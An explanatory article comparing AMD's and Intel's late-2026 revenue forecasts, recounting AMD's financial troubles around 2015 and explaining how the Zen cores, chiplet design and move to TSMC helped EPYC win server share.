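# How AMD came to forecast higher quarterly revenue than Intel in late 2026

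## What do AMD and Intel sell, and what did each forecast for the end of 2026?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel are American semiconductor companies based in Santa Clara, California. They compete to sell the main processors for personal computers and for servers, the data center computers that do work for many users over a network. Intel has always been the larger company. In the mid-2010s its revenue (income from sales before subtracting costs) was about fourteen times AMD's. In the third quarter of 2026 Intel's revenue was still higher, at $16.5 billion compared with AMD's $13.4 billion.

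AMD has forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, and Intel has forecast between $15 billion and $16 billion. If both forecasts hold, AMD's quarterly revenue will exceed Intel's for the first time. The quarter ends in late December, and neither company will report results for it before 2027.

### Processors, accelerators and factories

AMD and Intel both sell central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system and programs. AMD sells Ryzen CPUs for personal computers and EPYC CPUs for servers. Intel's equivalents are Core and Xeon.

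All four lines use x86, an instruction set, which is the fixed list of elementary commands that a processor can carry out. Software translated into x86 commands runs on either company's chips, so a cloud company can fill one data hall with Xeon and the next with EPYC without rewriting its programs. This makes the two suppliers unusually direct rivals, but it also gives them a shared interest in keeping x86 popular. When Intel published its results in January 2026, its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, called x86 "the world's most widely deployed high-performance compute architecture". *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that the two companies worked together to improve how PyTorch, a common toolkit for building AI models, runs on x86 CPUs.

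An AI accelerator is a different kind of chip, which companies use to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) or descend from them. A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time, and the arithmetic in an AI model consists largely of such calculations. AMD's accelerator line is called Instinct. Accelerators still need CPUs to prepare data and hand out work, and AMD now sells the two together. Its Helios product is a rack-scale system, a whole cabinet of accelerators, CPUs and networking that customers buy as one unit. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are already running work on the first of these cabinets (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Intel is at an earlier stage with data center GPUs. In October 2026 it still described its GPU D-Series as a coming product, and its data center business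 depends mainly on Xeon.

The companies also differ in who makes the chips. AMD is fabless, meaning it designs chips but owns no chip factories. It relies on foundries, which are companies that manufacture chips for others, and its most important foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. In its release for the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) listed among its risks that outside manufacturers might not deliver enough chips or might deliver them late.

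Intel designs chips and makes most of them itself. Its second-quarter release lists property, plant and equipment of $105.7 billion as of 27 June 2026, more than half of its total assets (Intel, 2026). Like AMD, Intel also buys some manufacturing from outside foundries. It wants to be a foundry for other chip designers, but it named no major outside customer when it reported its third quarter.

### What each company counts where

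Large companies divide their sales among reporting segments, and the two sets of segments here only roughly correspond.

AMD has three business segments. *Segment Reporting*, a note in AMD's accounts, lists both AI accelerators and server CPUs under the first, Data Center. The second, Client and Gaming, was two separate segments until the start of 2025, and AMD still reports revenue for each half. Client is mainly Ryzen processors for PCs, while Gaming covers graphics cards and the "semi-custom" chips that AMD designs for a particular customer's product, such as a games console. The third, Embedded, sells chips that go inside other equipment, from industrial robots to test instruments.

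Intel Products consists of two segments. Data Center and AI (DCAI) sells Xeon processors and custom chips that Intel designs for individual customers. The Client Computing and Physical AI Group (CCPG), called the Client Computing Group until recently, sells PC processors and chips for robots and similar machines. Intel Foundry, the manufacturing arm, is a separate segment. Intel groups its remaining businesses under "All Other". The best known of these is Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

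The table gives figures for the third quarter of 2026 along these lines. The AMD figures come from Blackwood's account, except for Embedded, which comes from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results. The Intel figures come from Blackwood's article on Intel and Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Intel's "All Other" figure is the total minus the other lines. "Year over year" means compared with the same quarter a year earlier.

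| Company | Line | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Year over year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Data Center | 8.546 | +97% |
| AMD | Client | 2.949 | +7% |
| AMD | Gaming | 0.773 | −40% |
| AMD | Embedded | 1.109 | +29% |
| AMD | Total | 13.377 | +45% |
| Intel | Data Center and AI (DCAI) | 7.3 | +78% |
| Intel | Client Computing and Physical AI (CCPG) | 8.1 | −5% |
| Intel | Intel Foundry | 6.7 | +58% |
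| Intel | All Other | about 0.7 | – |
| Intel | Internal sales, taken out | −6.3 | – |
| Intel | Total | 16.5 | +21% |

AMD's data center revenue was already about $1.2 billion higher than Intel's in the third quarter. It had also been higher in the second quarter, at $6.7 billion against $6.3 billion. Intel led overall in the third quarter because of personal computers, where its client group sold nearly three times as much as AMD's. AMD's data center segment includes a large accelerator business, while Intel's is mostly CPUs, so AMD's lead there does not by itself mean that it sells more server CPUs.

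Intel's 21% growth figure slightly understates the growth of its remaining businesses. Intel's accounts included Altera, a maker of programmable chips, until 11 September 2025, when Intel sold 51% of it. Revenue for the third quarter of 2025 therefore includes most of a quarter of Altera's sales, while revenue for the third quarter of 2026 includes none.

### Why most of Intel's foundry revenue drops out

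Intel reported revenue of $16.5 billion. Its four business lines add up to about $22.8 billion, well above anything AMD has forecast, but that total includes $6.3 billion of internal sales, which Intel lists as "intersegment eliminations". *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) describes these as transactions between Intel Foundry and the units that design Intel's chips.

In a hypothetical example, Intel Foundry charges DCAI $300 to make a server processor, and DCAI sells it to a server manufacturer for $1,000. The two segments record a total of $1,300 in revenue, but only $1,000 came from outside Intel. Intel subtracts the $300 internal charge from its company-wide revenue so that it doesn't count the manufacturing work twice.

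If AMD sells a similar chip at the same price, it collects $1,000 from the customer and pays TSMC $300 to make the chip. AMD records the $300 as a cost and TSMC records it as revenue, so AMD's revenue is $1,000, the same as Intel's. Owning factories therefore neither raises nor lowers Intel's revenue from chips it designs, and both companies' totals measure sales to outsiders.

Intel Foundry's sales to outside customers count toward Intel's total revenue, but they are small. In the third quarter, foundry revenue exceeded internal sales by only about $0.4 billion. For all of 2025, Intel reported $17.8 billion of foundry revenue and $17.7 billion of eliminations. Most of the foundry's 58% growth in the third quarter must therefore have come from larger orders by Intel's own product units, so it adds little to the total that should be compared with AMD's.

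### Which figures depend on accounting choices

AMD and Intel both report their official results under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Each also publishes non-GAAP figures that leave out items management considers unrepresentative of the business, such as stock-based pay and the gradual write-down of assets from acquisitions.

The choice between GAAP and non-GAAP figures can greatly affect reported profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel had a GAAP net loss of $11.0 billion but a non-GAAP net profit of $2.2 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from a $12.5 billion accounting loss related to Intel shares awaiting release to the US Department of Commerce. The difference was smaller in AMD's third quarter, when net income was $2.43 billion under GAAP and $3.47 billion after adjustment. One of the adjustments was for a $1.1 billion change in the value of warrants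 that give AMD's customers the right to buy its shares at a set price.

AMD reported the same second-quarter revenue, $11,536 million, in its GAAP and non-GAAP tables, and Intel leaves the non-GAAP column for revenue blank. The revenue crossover therefore doesn't depend on non-GAAP adjustments.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products, can be reported under GAAP or with adjustments. AMD's for the third quarter was 54% under GAAP and 56% after adjustment. Intel's was 43% under GAAP.

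### The two forecasts

Guidance is a company's published forecast for a coming quarter. It is usually a range, and commentators tend to quote the midpoint. Guidance does not bind the company. AMD and Intel both attach long lists of risks to theirs and state that they have no duty to update the figures if circumstances change.

Intel published its forecast with its third-quarter results on 29 October 2026. It expects fourth-quarter revenue of $15.0 billion to $16.0 billion. The midpoint, $15.5 billion, would be about 13% above the $13.7 billion of a year earlier but about 6% below the third quarter. Intel had warned of a continuing slowdown in the PC market. It also expects a non-GAAP gross margin of 38.0%.

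AMD followed with its forecast on Tuesday 3 November. It expects revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, and a non-GAAP gross margin of about 55%, 凤凰网 reports. The revenue range is therefore $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. The midpoint would be about 66% higher than a year earlier and 27% higher than the previous quarter.

The bottom of AMD's forecast range is $0.49 billion above the top of Intel's, so Intel can stay ahead only if at least one company's revenue falls outside its range. At the midpoints, AMD would lead by $1.5 billion, or roughly 10%. If AMD came in at the top of its range and Intel at the bottom, the lead would be about $2.5 billion.

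Actual revenue can differ from a forecast. AMD forecast third-quarter revenue of $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million, and reported $13.377 billion, slightly above that range. Intel reported $16.51 billion, which was above the midpoint of its forecast of $15.8 billion to $16.8 billion but within the range, although Zinsner said the company had exceeded its revenue guidance. If AMD also exceeded its fourth-quarter forecast, its lead over Intel would widen, but the third-quarter result doesn't show how likely AMD is to fall short.

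Most of the expected change comes from AMD. From third-quarter results to the midpoints of the fourth-quarter forecasts, AMD's revenue rises by about $3.6 billion and Intel's falls by about $1.0 billion. If Intel instead repeated its third-quarter revenue of $16.51 billion, AMD's midpoint would still be about half a billion dollars higher. AMD's lead would be less certain, though, because the low end of its range, $16.49 billion, is slightly below Intel's third-quarter figure.

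The two fourth quarters also cover nearly the same weeks, which can't be assumed because many American companies end their financial years at unusual times. AMD's financial year closes on 26 December 2026, according to IT之家's *AMD 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 61.08 亿美元，同比增长 116.29%* (2026), another Chinese report on its results. Intel's calendar has matched AMD's so far, with both companies closing their second quarters on 27 June and their third on 26 September.

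Even if AMD led in the fourth quarter, Intel would still have higher revenue for the full year. AMD's revenue was $21.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and $13.4 billion in the third quarter, so another $17 billion would bring its total for the year to about $52 billion. Intel's second and third quarters, plus the midpoint of its new guidance, already come to about $48 billion. Adding the first quarter, for which Intel had forecast at least $11.7 billion, would bring its total to around $60 billion.

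### Who compared them

AMD's release forecast revenue of $17 billion for AMD and gave no forecast for Intel. The next day, 4 November, Anton Shilov compared the two companies' forecasts in Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. A day later, *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* (Dina, 2026) credited Tom's Hardware with making the comparison first. Both headlines attribute the expectation to AMD, but journalists inferred it from two separate announcements, and the inference is easy to check.

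Before each company gave its forecast, financial analysts' average estimates already pointed to higher fourth-quarter revenue at AMD than at Intel. They expected $16.2 billion from AMD, according to an average from the data company LSEG that Dina quotes, and $15.61 billion from Intel, as Martin reports. The two averages come from different reports several days apart, so the gap of about $0.6 billion is approximate. AMD's forecast more than doubled that gap, mainly because it was $0.8 billion higher than analysts had expected.

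## How close was AMD to insolvency in the mid-2010s?

In 2015 AMD lost $660 million on revenue of $4.0 billion, and its shares fell below $2. Accounts of its recovery often say it nearly went bankrupt. KVIA's *From the brink of bankruptcy to a 1,300% stock gain*, a CNN Business story, describes AMD as "staring down a potential bankruptcy" when Lisa Su became chief executive in 2014. ITC.ua's *Sony PlayStation 4 saved AMD from bankruptcy* quotes an AMD manager, Renato Fragale, who wrote that the console "helped AMD avoid bankruptcy".

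AMD's accounts support a weaker version of the claim. The company was in serious trouble, more so in 2015 than in 2014, but it had two to three years before it would have run out of money.

### The accounts for 2014 to 2016

The AMD figures below come mainly from its 10-Ks, the annual reports it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for 2014, 2015 (AMD, 2016) and 2016. The Intel figures come from its published results for 2015 (Intel, 2016). Equity is what a company owns minus what it owes.

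| $ million | AMD 2014 | AMD 2015 | AMD 2016 | Intel 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,506 | 3,991 | 4,272 | 55,355 |
| Net profit or loss | −403 | −660 | −497 | +11,420 |
| Cash from operations | −98 | −226 | +90 | about +19,000 |
| Research and development | 1,072 | 947 | 1,008 | 12,128 |
| Cash and liquid investments, year end | 1,040 | 785 | 1,264 | 25,313 |
| Debt, year end | about 2,200 | 2,260 | about 1,400 | 22,670 |
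| Equity, year end | 187 | −412 | 416 | 61,085 |

In 2015, Intel spent three times AMD's revenue on research and development. Its dividends, at $4.6 billion, were also more than AMD's revenue.

AMD's loss in 2014 made its finances look worse than they were. Su took over from Rory Read on 8 October, just after a quarter in which AMD made a profit of $17 million. AMD (2015) reported a loss of $364 million for the next quarter, but $233 million of that was a write-down of goodwill, the value AMD had recorded for past acquisitions beyond their identifiable assets. A write-down lowers reported profit without using cash. AMD's operations used $98 million of cash that year, but this included a $200 million payment still owed under a 2012 settlement with the company that had taken over its factories. Without that payment, operations would have brought in about $100 million.

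AMD's revenue fell 28% in 2015, and the company lost money in all four quarters. By the end of June its equity had fallen to minus $141 million, according to its quarterly accounts, and by December it was minus $412 million.

A company with negative equity is insolvent in one sense, since the recorded value of what it owns is less than what it owes. But that recorded value leaves out most of the value of chip designs the company has developed itself, and investors still valued AMD at about $1.45 billion on 12 February 2016, when its 793 million shares closed at $1.83 each. Companies can also operate for years with negative equity if they can pay their bills, so AMD's survival depended on its cash.

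### How long would the cash have lasted?

AMD had $785 million in cash at the end of 2015. Its operations had used $226 million during the year, and it had spent another $96 million on property and equipment. At that combined rate of $322 million a year, the cash would have lasted almost two and a half years, until about the middle of 2018. Dividing the cash by the year's net loss gives only about 14 months, which is too short because the loss included costs that used no cash, such as depreciation and stock pay.

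AMD's cash fell by $69 million to $716 million in the next quarter, the first of 2016, according to the company's release as reproduced by Planet 3DNow!. At that rate, the cash would have run out in about ten more quarters, close to the date estimated above.

Both estimates are rough. AMD couldn't have spent all its cash, because it had to pay for chips before customers paid for them. But it had drawn only $230 million of a $500 million credit line and could have borrowed more, although the lenders limited its borrowing to a share of what customers owed it.

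AMD also had no large debt repayment due soon. The first of its notes (bonds sold to investors), totaling $600 million, were due in March 2019, followed by $450 million in 2020, $475 million in 2022 and $500 million in 2024. AMD listed the $230 million it had borrowed on its credit line as due in 2016, but the credit agreement ran until April 2020. Until 2019, AMD mainly had to pay interest on this debt, about $148 million a year.

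Default was foreseeable but not imminent. If AMD had kept losing cash at the 2015 rate, it would have run short in 2018 and could not have repaid the 2019 notes without new financing. Early in 2015, Hedge Fund Alpha declined to rule out bankruptcy. Moody's cut AMD's credit rating to Caa1 that July, and Standard & Poor's cut it to CCC+ in October, both of which indicate a high risk of default. In January 2016, CIO's *AMD revenue falls 22 percent as normally dependable console chips falter* pointed out that Nasdaq could start removing AMD from the exchange if its shares, then at $1.95, spent 30 days below $1. AMD told investors that it had enough money for the next 12 months but might need to borrow or sell shares after that.

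Much of this breathing space came from refinancing that AMD did before Su became chief executive. In February and June 2014, under Read, it sold $1.1 billion of new notes due in 2019 and 2024. It used most of the money to buy back $487 million of notes due in 2015 and $500 million due in 2017. If AMD had still had to repay the $487 million in 2015, it would have ended the year with roughly $300 million, less than a year's supply at the rate it was using cash. The claim that it was on the brink of bankruptcy would then have been accurate.

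### Why AMD was losing money

Most of the damage was in PC processors and graphics chips. AMD's revenue from these fell from $4.7 billion in 2012 to $1.8 billion in 2015, including a 42% drop in 2015. AMD blamed stronger competition, weak demand (especially in China), and computer makers delaying orders until Windows 10 came out. But a weak PC market can explain only a small part of the decline, because Intel's PC revenue fell only 8% in 2015. The comparison is inexact, since AMD's business also included graphics cards.

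AMD's processors were also uncompetitive. Since 2011 it had based its main ones on a design called Bulldozer. A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program. In Bulldozer, each pair of cores shared some circuits, including those that fetch and decode instructions and those that do arithmetic on numbers with decimals. This saved space, so AMD could put eight cores on a desktop chip. Bulldozer also split the handling of each instruction into many short steps, which was meant to let the chip run at a high clock speed (the number of cycles it completes per second).

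A core's speed is roughly the work it does per cycle multiplied by its clock speed, so a core that does 25% less work per cycle than another needs a 33% higher clock speed to keep up. Bulldozer cores did less work per cycle than Intel's, and AMD couldn't raise the clock speed enough to compensate because power use and heat rise steeply as a chip runs faster. Eight cores helped with software that could divide its work among them, but many PC programs relied on one or two. AMD revised the design several times without closing the gap. At the end of 2015, its FX processors for desktop enthusiasts still used Piledriver, the first revision.

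High power use matters even more in servers, which run all day in large numbers, and AMD had almost disappeared from that market. It didn't publish its server revenue, but included it in a segment with console chips and embedded processors. Five customers, including Sony and Microsoft, accounted for about 95% of that segment's $2.2 billion of revenue in 2015, leaving about $110 million from all the others. AMD's server sales could have been higher than $110 million, since some of the five may have been server makers, but Intel's data center group had revenue of $16.0 billion that year. AMD described its next processor design as a "re-entry" into server computing.

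The third problem was AMD's contract with the owner of its former factories. AMD made its own processors until March 2009, when it and an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government formed GlobalFoundries to take over the factories. AMD agreed to buy all its PC and server processors from GlobalFoundries, with limited exceptions, under a contract that could run until 2024. It later committed to buying set quantities of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips.

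Changing these terms was expensive. In March 2012 AMD paid $425 million in cash and gave up its remaining $278 million stake in GlobalFoundries for the right to have certain chips made elsewhere for a limited time. That December it agreed to pay another $320 million because it wanted fewer wafers than it had promised to buy. The two settlements cost $745 million in cash, nearly as much as AMD held at the end of 2015. Including the surrendered stake, they accounted for more than four fifths of its $1.18 billion loss in 2012.

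Even if AMD had kept its factories, it could not have afforded to keep pace with Intel's investment. AMD spent $96 million on property and equipment in 2015, while Intel was planning capital spending of $9.5 billion for 2016, more than twice AMD's revenue. Splitting off the factories relieved AMD of that expense but left it tied to one supplier, which it had to pay even when its own sales fell.

### What kept AMD going

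Game consoles brought in money for AMD while its PC business was making losses. AMD designed the main chips for Sony's PlayStation 4 and Microsoft's Xbox One, each combining a CPU and a GPU, and began shipping this type of chip in the second quarter of 2013. Revenue in the segment that included them rose from $698 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2014. Console makers also paid AMD fees for design work, which covered part of the development cost.

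Console chips had lower margins than AMD's other products, but their segment made $909 million in operating profit from 2013 to 2015. That is more than the cash AMD had at the end of 2015, which makes Fragale's claim plausible for the console business as a whole. AMD didn't report profits for individual consoles, so its accounts don't show how much came from the PlayStation 4.

AMD also raised cash by selling assets. In October 2015 it agreed to sell an 85% stake in its chip testing and packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. The sale closed in April 2016 and brought in $342 million after costs, slightly more than a year's cash losses at the 2015 rate. AMD reported a net profit of $69 million that quarter, according to its quarterly filing, the *10-Q*, because it recorded a pre-tax gain of $146 million on the sale.

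In February 2016 AMD formed a joint venture with another Chinese company, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, to develop server processors for the Chinese market. AMD licensed its technology to the venture for about $293 million, payable over several years as the work reached agreed milestones. AMD received $97 million in 2016. Its operations generated $90 million of cash that year, so without the license payments, its operations would have used slightly more cash than they brought in.

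Meanwhile Su was narrowing what AMD worked on. Early in 2015 the company closed SeaMicro, a business that sold complete server systems, and later that year it began cutting about 5% of its staff. Research and development spending fell by $125 million in 2015, almost all of it in the PC and graphics segment. In 2016 AMD cut research spending in that segment by another $90 million but raised it by $138 million in the server and console segment.

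These figures fit the usual account that Su concentrated AMD's money on a new CPU design, Zen, although AMD didn't publish what it spent on Zen. Su inherited the project from Read. In the second quarter of 2014, while he was still chief executive, AMD announced plans for two new high-performance cores, one for x86 and one for ARM, a rival instruction set common in phones. The x86 core became Zen, but AMD never brought the ARM core to market. Su protected the x86 project while she cut other work.

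AMD reduced and refinanced its debt in September 2016. It sold 115 million new shares for $667 million after costs, along with $805 million of notes that paid 2.125% interest and that investors could exchange for shares at about $8 each. It used the money to pay off its credit line and buy back older notes. The amount due in 2019 fell from $600 million to $196 million, and annual interest fell from $148 million to $88 million. The total AMD owed fell from about $2.26 billion to $1.77 billion. Its reported debt fell further, from about $2.2 billion to $1.4 billion, because accounting rules allowed it to leave out part of the value of the new notes. AMD's equity was positive again by the end of September.

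If AMD had sold the shares in February, at $1.83 each, it would have had to issue about 365 million to raise the same amount, nearly half as many as already existed. By the time of the sale in September, the price was several times higher, helped by strong sales of new graphics chips and expectations for Zen processors, which the company had not yet begun selling.

AMD was still paying to loosen its contract with GlobalFoundries. In August 2016 it agreed to pay $100 million and issue a warrant for 75 million shares in exchange for the right to have some of its newer chips made elsewhere. The resulting $340 million charge accounted for about two thirds of AMD's loss that year. AMD also had to spend at least $3.3 billion with GlobalFoundries between 2017 and 2020, so it needed its new processors to sell.

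## How did Zen and EPYC take business from Intel?

AMD began selling its first Zen processors, the Ryzen 7 desktop chips, on 2 March 2017. Its first EPYC server chips followed in June. At the end of that year AMD supplied less than 1% of new x86 server processors, according to Mercury Research, a firm that tracks CPU shipments. By the third quarter of 2026 it supplied 35.5%.

Zen made AMD's cores competitive again, which won back some PC buyers within a year or two. Winning server customers took longer, and the way AMD built its chips helped there at least as much as the cores did. AMD assembled the chips from small pieces, and from 2019 it bought the most important pieces from TSMC.

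### What Zen changed in the core

AMD increased the number of instructions a core completes per clock cycle (IPC), partly by giving each Zen core its own copy of the circuits that Bulldozer's cores had shared in pairs.

Each Zen core can also run two threads (separate streams of instructions) at once. While one waits for data from memory, the other can use the idle circuits. Intel had sold processors with this feature for years, and PC Gamer's *AMD on approach for Zen landing* describes Zen as much closer to Intel's designs than Bulldozer was.

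Other changes kept the core supplied with work. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the core hasn't computed yet. The core guesses which path the program will take and starts on it instead of waiting. A wrong guess wastes that work, so AMD made the guesses more accurate. The core must also translate x86 instructions into simpler internal operations before executing them. Zen keeps recent translations in a small micro-op cache so that it doesn't have to translate the same loop every time it repeats. HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen Review* credits both features with part of the improvement.

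AMD also moved from 28 nm and 32 nm manufacturing to 14 nm, which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power. *The AMD Zen and Ryzen 7 Review* (Cutress, 2017) explains that power was one of AMD's three main goals for Zen, along with the core and its cache. AMD particularly wanted efficiency at high performance so that it could compete again.

AMD had promised 40% higher IPC and announced 52% at the launch, though it was starting from a low base. *AMD Launches Ryzen* (Cutress, 2017) notes that users had doubted even the 40%, at a time when a new processor generation typically brought 5% to 10%.

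A footnote in a press release by AMD (2017) shows where the 52% came from. AMD ran a Zen chip and a Piledriver chip at the same 3.4 GHz and estimated their scores on SPECint 2006, a set of test programs that mainly use whole numbers. Zen scored 31.5 and Piledriver 20.7. At that ratio, a Piledriver core would have needed to run at about 5.2 GHz to match a Zen core at 3.4 GHz.

The figure depends on the older core and the test used. AMD measured a 64% gain over Excavator, a later revision of Bulldozer, and Zen beat Piledriver by 76% in Cinebench, a test that renders a 3D image. The Zen system also had faster memory than the older ones, which may account for some of the gain.

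Independent tests broadly supported AMD. HotHardware found gains above 52% in some programs. In many of its tests, AMD's top model, the $499 Ryzen 7 1800X, beat or came close to Intel's eight-core Core i7-6900K, which cost about twice as much. Games were the main exception. Few games at the time could use eight cores, so Intel's four-core Core i7-7700K, which cost about $340, ran many of them faster.

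Zen cores had therefore roughly caught up with Intel's without clearly passing them. AMD's advantage was that it could sell more cores for the same money, in large part because it used chiplets.

### Why four small chips cost less than one big one

A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that works with others in one package as a single processor. The first EPYC had four, each with eight cores.

Factories make many chips at once on each wafer, then cut them apart. Tiny flaws land on the wafer at random, and in the simplest model a single flaw ruins the chip it lands on. If a wafer has D defects per square centimeter on average, a chip with an area of A square centimeters has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is the yield, the share of chips that work:

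Y = exp(−A × D)

Yield falls quickly as chips get larger. In *Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design* (Naffziger, Beck and colleagues, ISCA 2021), AMD estimated that a single 32-core chip would have measured 777 square millimeters. AMD instead made four chiplets of 213 square millimeters each. Their total area was 852 square millimeters, about 10% more than the single chip, because they needed extra circuits to communicate with each other.

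The table compares both designs at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a plausible rate for a mature process. The figures are for a standard 300 mm wafer and don't account for the wasted area around its edge.

| | One large chip | Four chiplets |
|---|---|---|
| Total area (mm²) | 777 | 852 |
| Yield | exp(−0.777) = 46% | exp(−0.213) = 81% for each chiplet |
| Silicon used per working processor (mm²) | 1,690 | 1,054 |
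| Working processors per wafer | about 42 | about 67 |

The chiplet version needs 1,054/1,690, or about 0.62, times as much silicon for each processor that works.

This saving depends on testing the chiplets before joining them. If AMD had joined them untested, all four would have worked 43% of the time (0.81 to the fourth power), compared with 46% for the single chip. By testing first, AMD loses 213 square millimeters of silicon to a typical defect, rather than 777. The Next Platform, which quotes the paper at length, gives the same explanation.

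AMD estimated that the four-chiplet design cost 0.59 times as much as the single chip, a figure it had used since at least August 2017 (TechPowerUp, 2017). The estimate is plausible, because the simple formula gives 0.59 at 0.11 defects per square centimeter. However, AMD based its estimate on internal defect data and never built the 777-square-millimeter single chip.

Chiplets save more when the defect rate is higher. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, their silicon costs about 36% as much as the single chip's, compared with 83% at 0.05 defects. Below about 0.016 defects, the single chip would be cheaper because the chiplets' extra area would outweigh their better yield. Chiplets are therefore most useful when a manufacturing process is new and still has many defects.

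The formula leaves out packaging, which costs more for four chips than for one, although Samuel Naffziger of AMD said in Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors* that the better yield easily outweighed this extra cost. It also counts every chip with a defect as waste, but companies can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a cheaper model. This helps large chips more because they have more defects.

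Chiplets also saved AMD design costs, which mattered because its research budget was small. Through most of 2017, AMD had to pay for only one Zen chip design. It put one of these chips in each mainstream Ryzen, two working ones in each Threadripper (a processor for high-end desktops) and four in each EPYC, and it sorted the chips by quality to decide which product each would go into.

The disadvantage of using chiplets was slower access to some memory. Each chiplet in the first EPYC controlled its own part of the memory, so a core that needed data from another chiplet's part had to request it over a link between the two. Programs ran well when they kept their data in memory attached to the chiplet using it, but large databases often couldn't do this.

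### Why the move to TSMC mattered most

AMD's contract with GlobalFoundries still covered its CPUs in 2017, so AMD would fall behind if GlobalFoundries did. AMD (2017) listed the contract among the company's risks on the day Ryzen went on sale.

GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in August 2018, and AMD said it would make its 7 nm products at TSMC. In January 2019, AMD and GlobalFoundries changed their contract so that AMD could buy chips made at 7 nm or smaller from any foundry without paying a penalty. AMD agreed to keep buying wafers made with older processes from GlobalFoundries.

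AMD launched its second EPYC generation, Rome, that August. Rome had up to eight chiplets with eight cores each, all made on TSMC's 7 nm process. A larger central chip, made by GlobalFoundries on its older process, handled memory and connections to the rest of the server. Circuits that send signals in and out of a processor shrink little on newer processes, as 3D InCites explains, so AMD would have gained little by paying TSMC's prices for them. The central chip also made memory delays more even, since every core now reached memory through it.

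The new process let AMD double the number of cores without doubling the power. The fastest EPYC of 2017 had 32 cores, a base speed of 2.2 GHz and a power rating of 180 watts. At Rome's launch, the top model had 64 cores, a base speed of 2.25 GHz and a power rating of 225 watts, which gave it about 60% more cores per watt.

Intel's mainstream Xeons had at most 28 cores in 2019 because manufacturing delays had kept the company on its 14 nm process. Its top mainstream model listed for about $10,000, compared with about $7,000 for AMD's 64-core chip. Large customers pay less than list price, but a gap that size gave even those that had always bought Intel a reason to test EPYC.

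AMD's engineers had also improved the core. AMD said that the new design and the 7 nm process had both contributed to the gain, TechPowerUp reported. AMD put the new core's IPC gain at about 15%, which was small next to a doubling of cores. Doubling the cores at 14 nm would have used too much power to be practical.

Chiplets made it easier for AMD to move to 7 nm early. Each of Rome's eight core chiplets measured only about 74 square millimeters. If the young process had 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 86% of the chiplets would have worked, compared with 31% of single chips as large as all eight combined. AMD calculated that a 16-core desktop processor made as a single 7 nm chip would have cost more than twice as much as the chiplet version, according to Notebookcheck's *AMD says chiplet design can cut costs by more than half*.

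### Six generations of EPYC

AMD has launched a new main EPYC generation about every two years, as the table shows. The process listed for each generation is the one used for its cores.

| Generation | Launch | Core | Process | Most cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naples | June 2017 | Zen | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | 32 |
| Rome | August 2019 | Zen 2 | TSMC 7 nm | 64 |
| Milan | March 2021 | Zen 3 | TSMC 7 nm | 64 |
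| Genoa | November 2022 | Zen 4 | TSMC 5 nm | 96 |
| Turin | October 2024 | Zen 5 and Zen 5c | TSMC 4 nm and 3 nm | 192 |
| Venice | 2026 | Zen 6 and Zen 6c | TSMC 2 nm | 256 |

The "c" cores run the same software as the standard ones but are smaller and usually slower, so AMD can fit more of them into a package. They suit cloud companies, which rent out cores in large numbers. AMD first offered them in 2023 in Bergamo, a 128-core variant of Genoa. Turin has up to 128 standard cores or 192 "c" cores.

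Milan is the best evidence that AMD's progress didn't depend only on TSMC's processes. It had the same number of cores as Rome and used the same 7 nm generation, but AMD measured 19% higher IPC. One reason was that all eight cores on a chiplet now shared one large cache, where Rome had split them into two groups of four. Turin raised IPC further, by up to 17% in ordinary business and cloud programs and up to 37% in AI and scientific computing, according to AMD's own measurements (2024).

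Intel first matched Rome's 64 cores in a mainstream Xeon in December 2023, more than four years after Rome's launch. By then AMD was selling processors with 128 cores. Intel's Xeon 6 line, launched in 2024, has largely closed the gap in core count.

### How much of the market AMD has taken

Mercury Research counts the x86 processors that AMD and Intel ship. The table gives AMD's percentage of units, and Intel has almost all of the rest. The server figures leave out Arm processors, including those Amazon designs for its own data centers, so AMD's share of all server CPUs is smaller.

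| Quarter | Servers | Desktops | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Q4 2018 | 3.2 | 15.8 | 12.1 |
| Q4 2019 | 4.5 | 18.3 | 16.2 |
| Q4 2020 | 7.1 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| Q4 2021 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.6 |
| Q4 2022 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Q4 2023 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 23.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 26.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 28.9 |
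| Q3 2026 | 35.5 | 29.9 | above 28.9 |

AMD's server share has risen every year since 2017, but its PC share has been less steady. Its desktop share was hardly higher at the end of 2023 than four years earlier, partly because AMD favored servers and expensive PC chips when TSMC's capacity was short in 2021.

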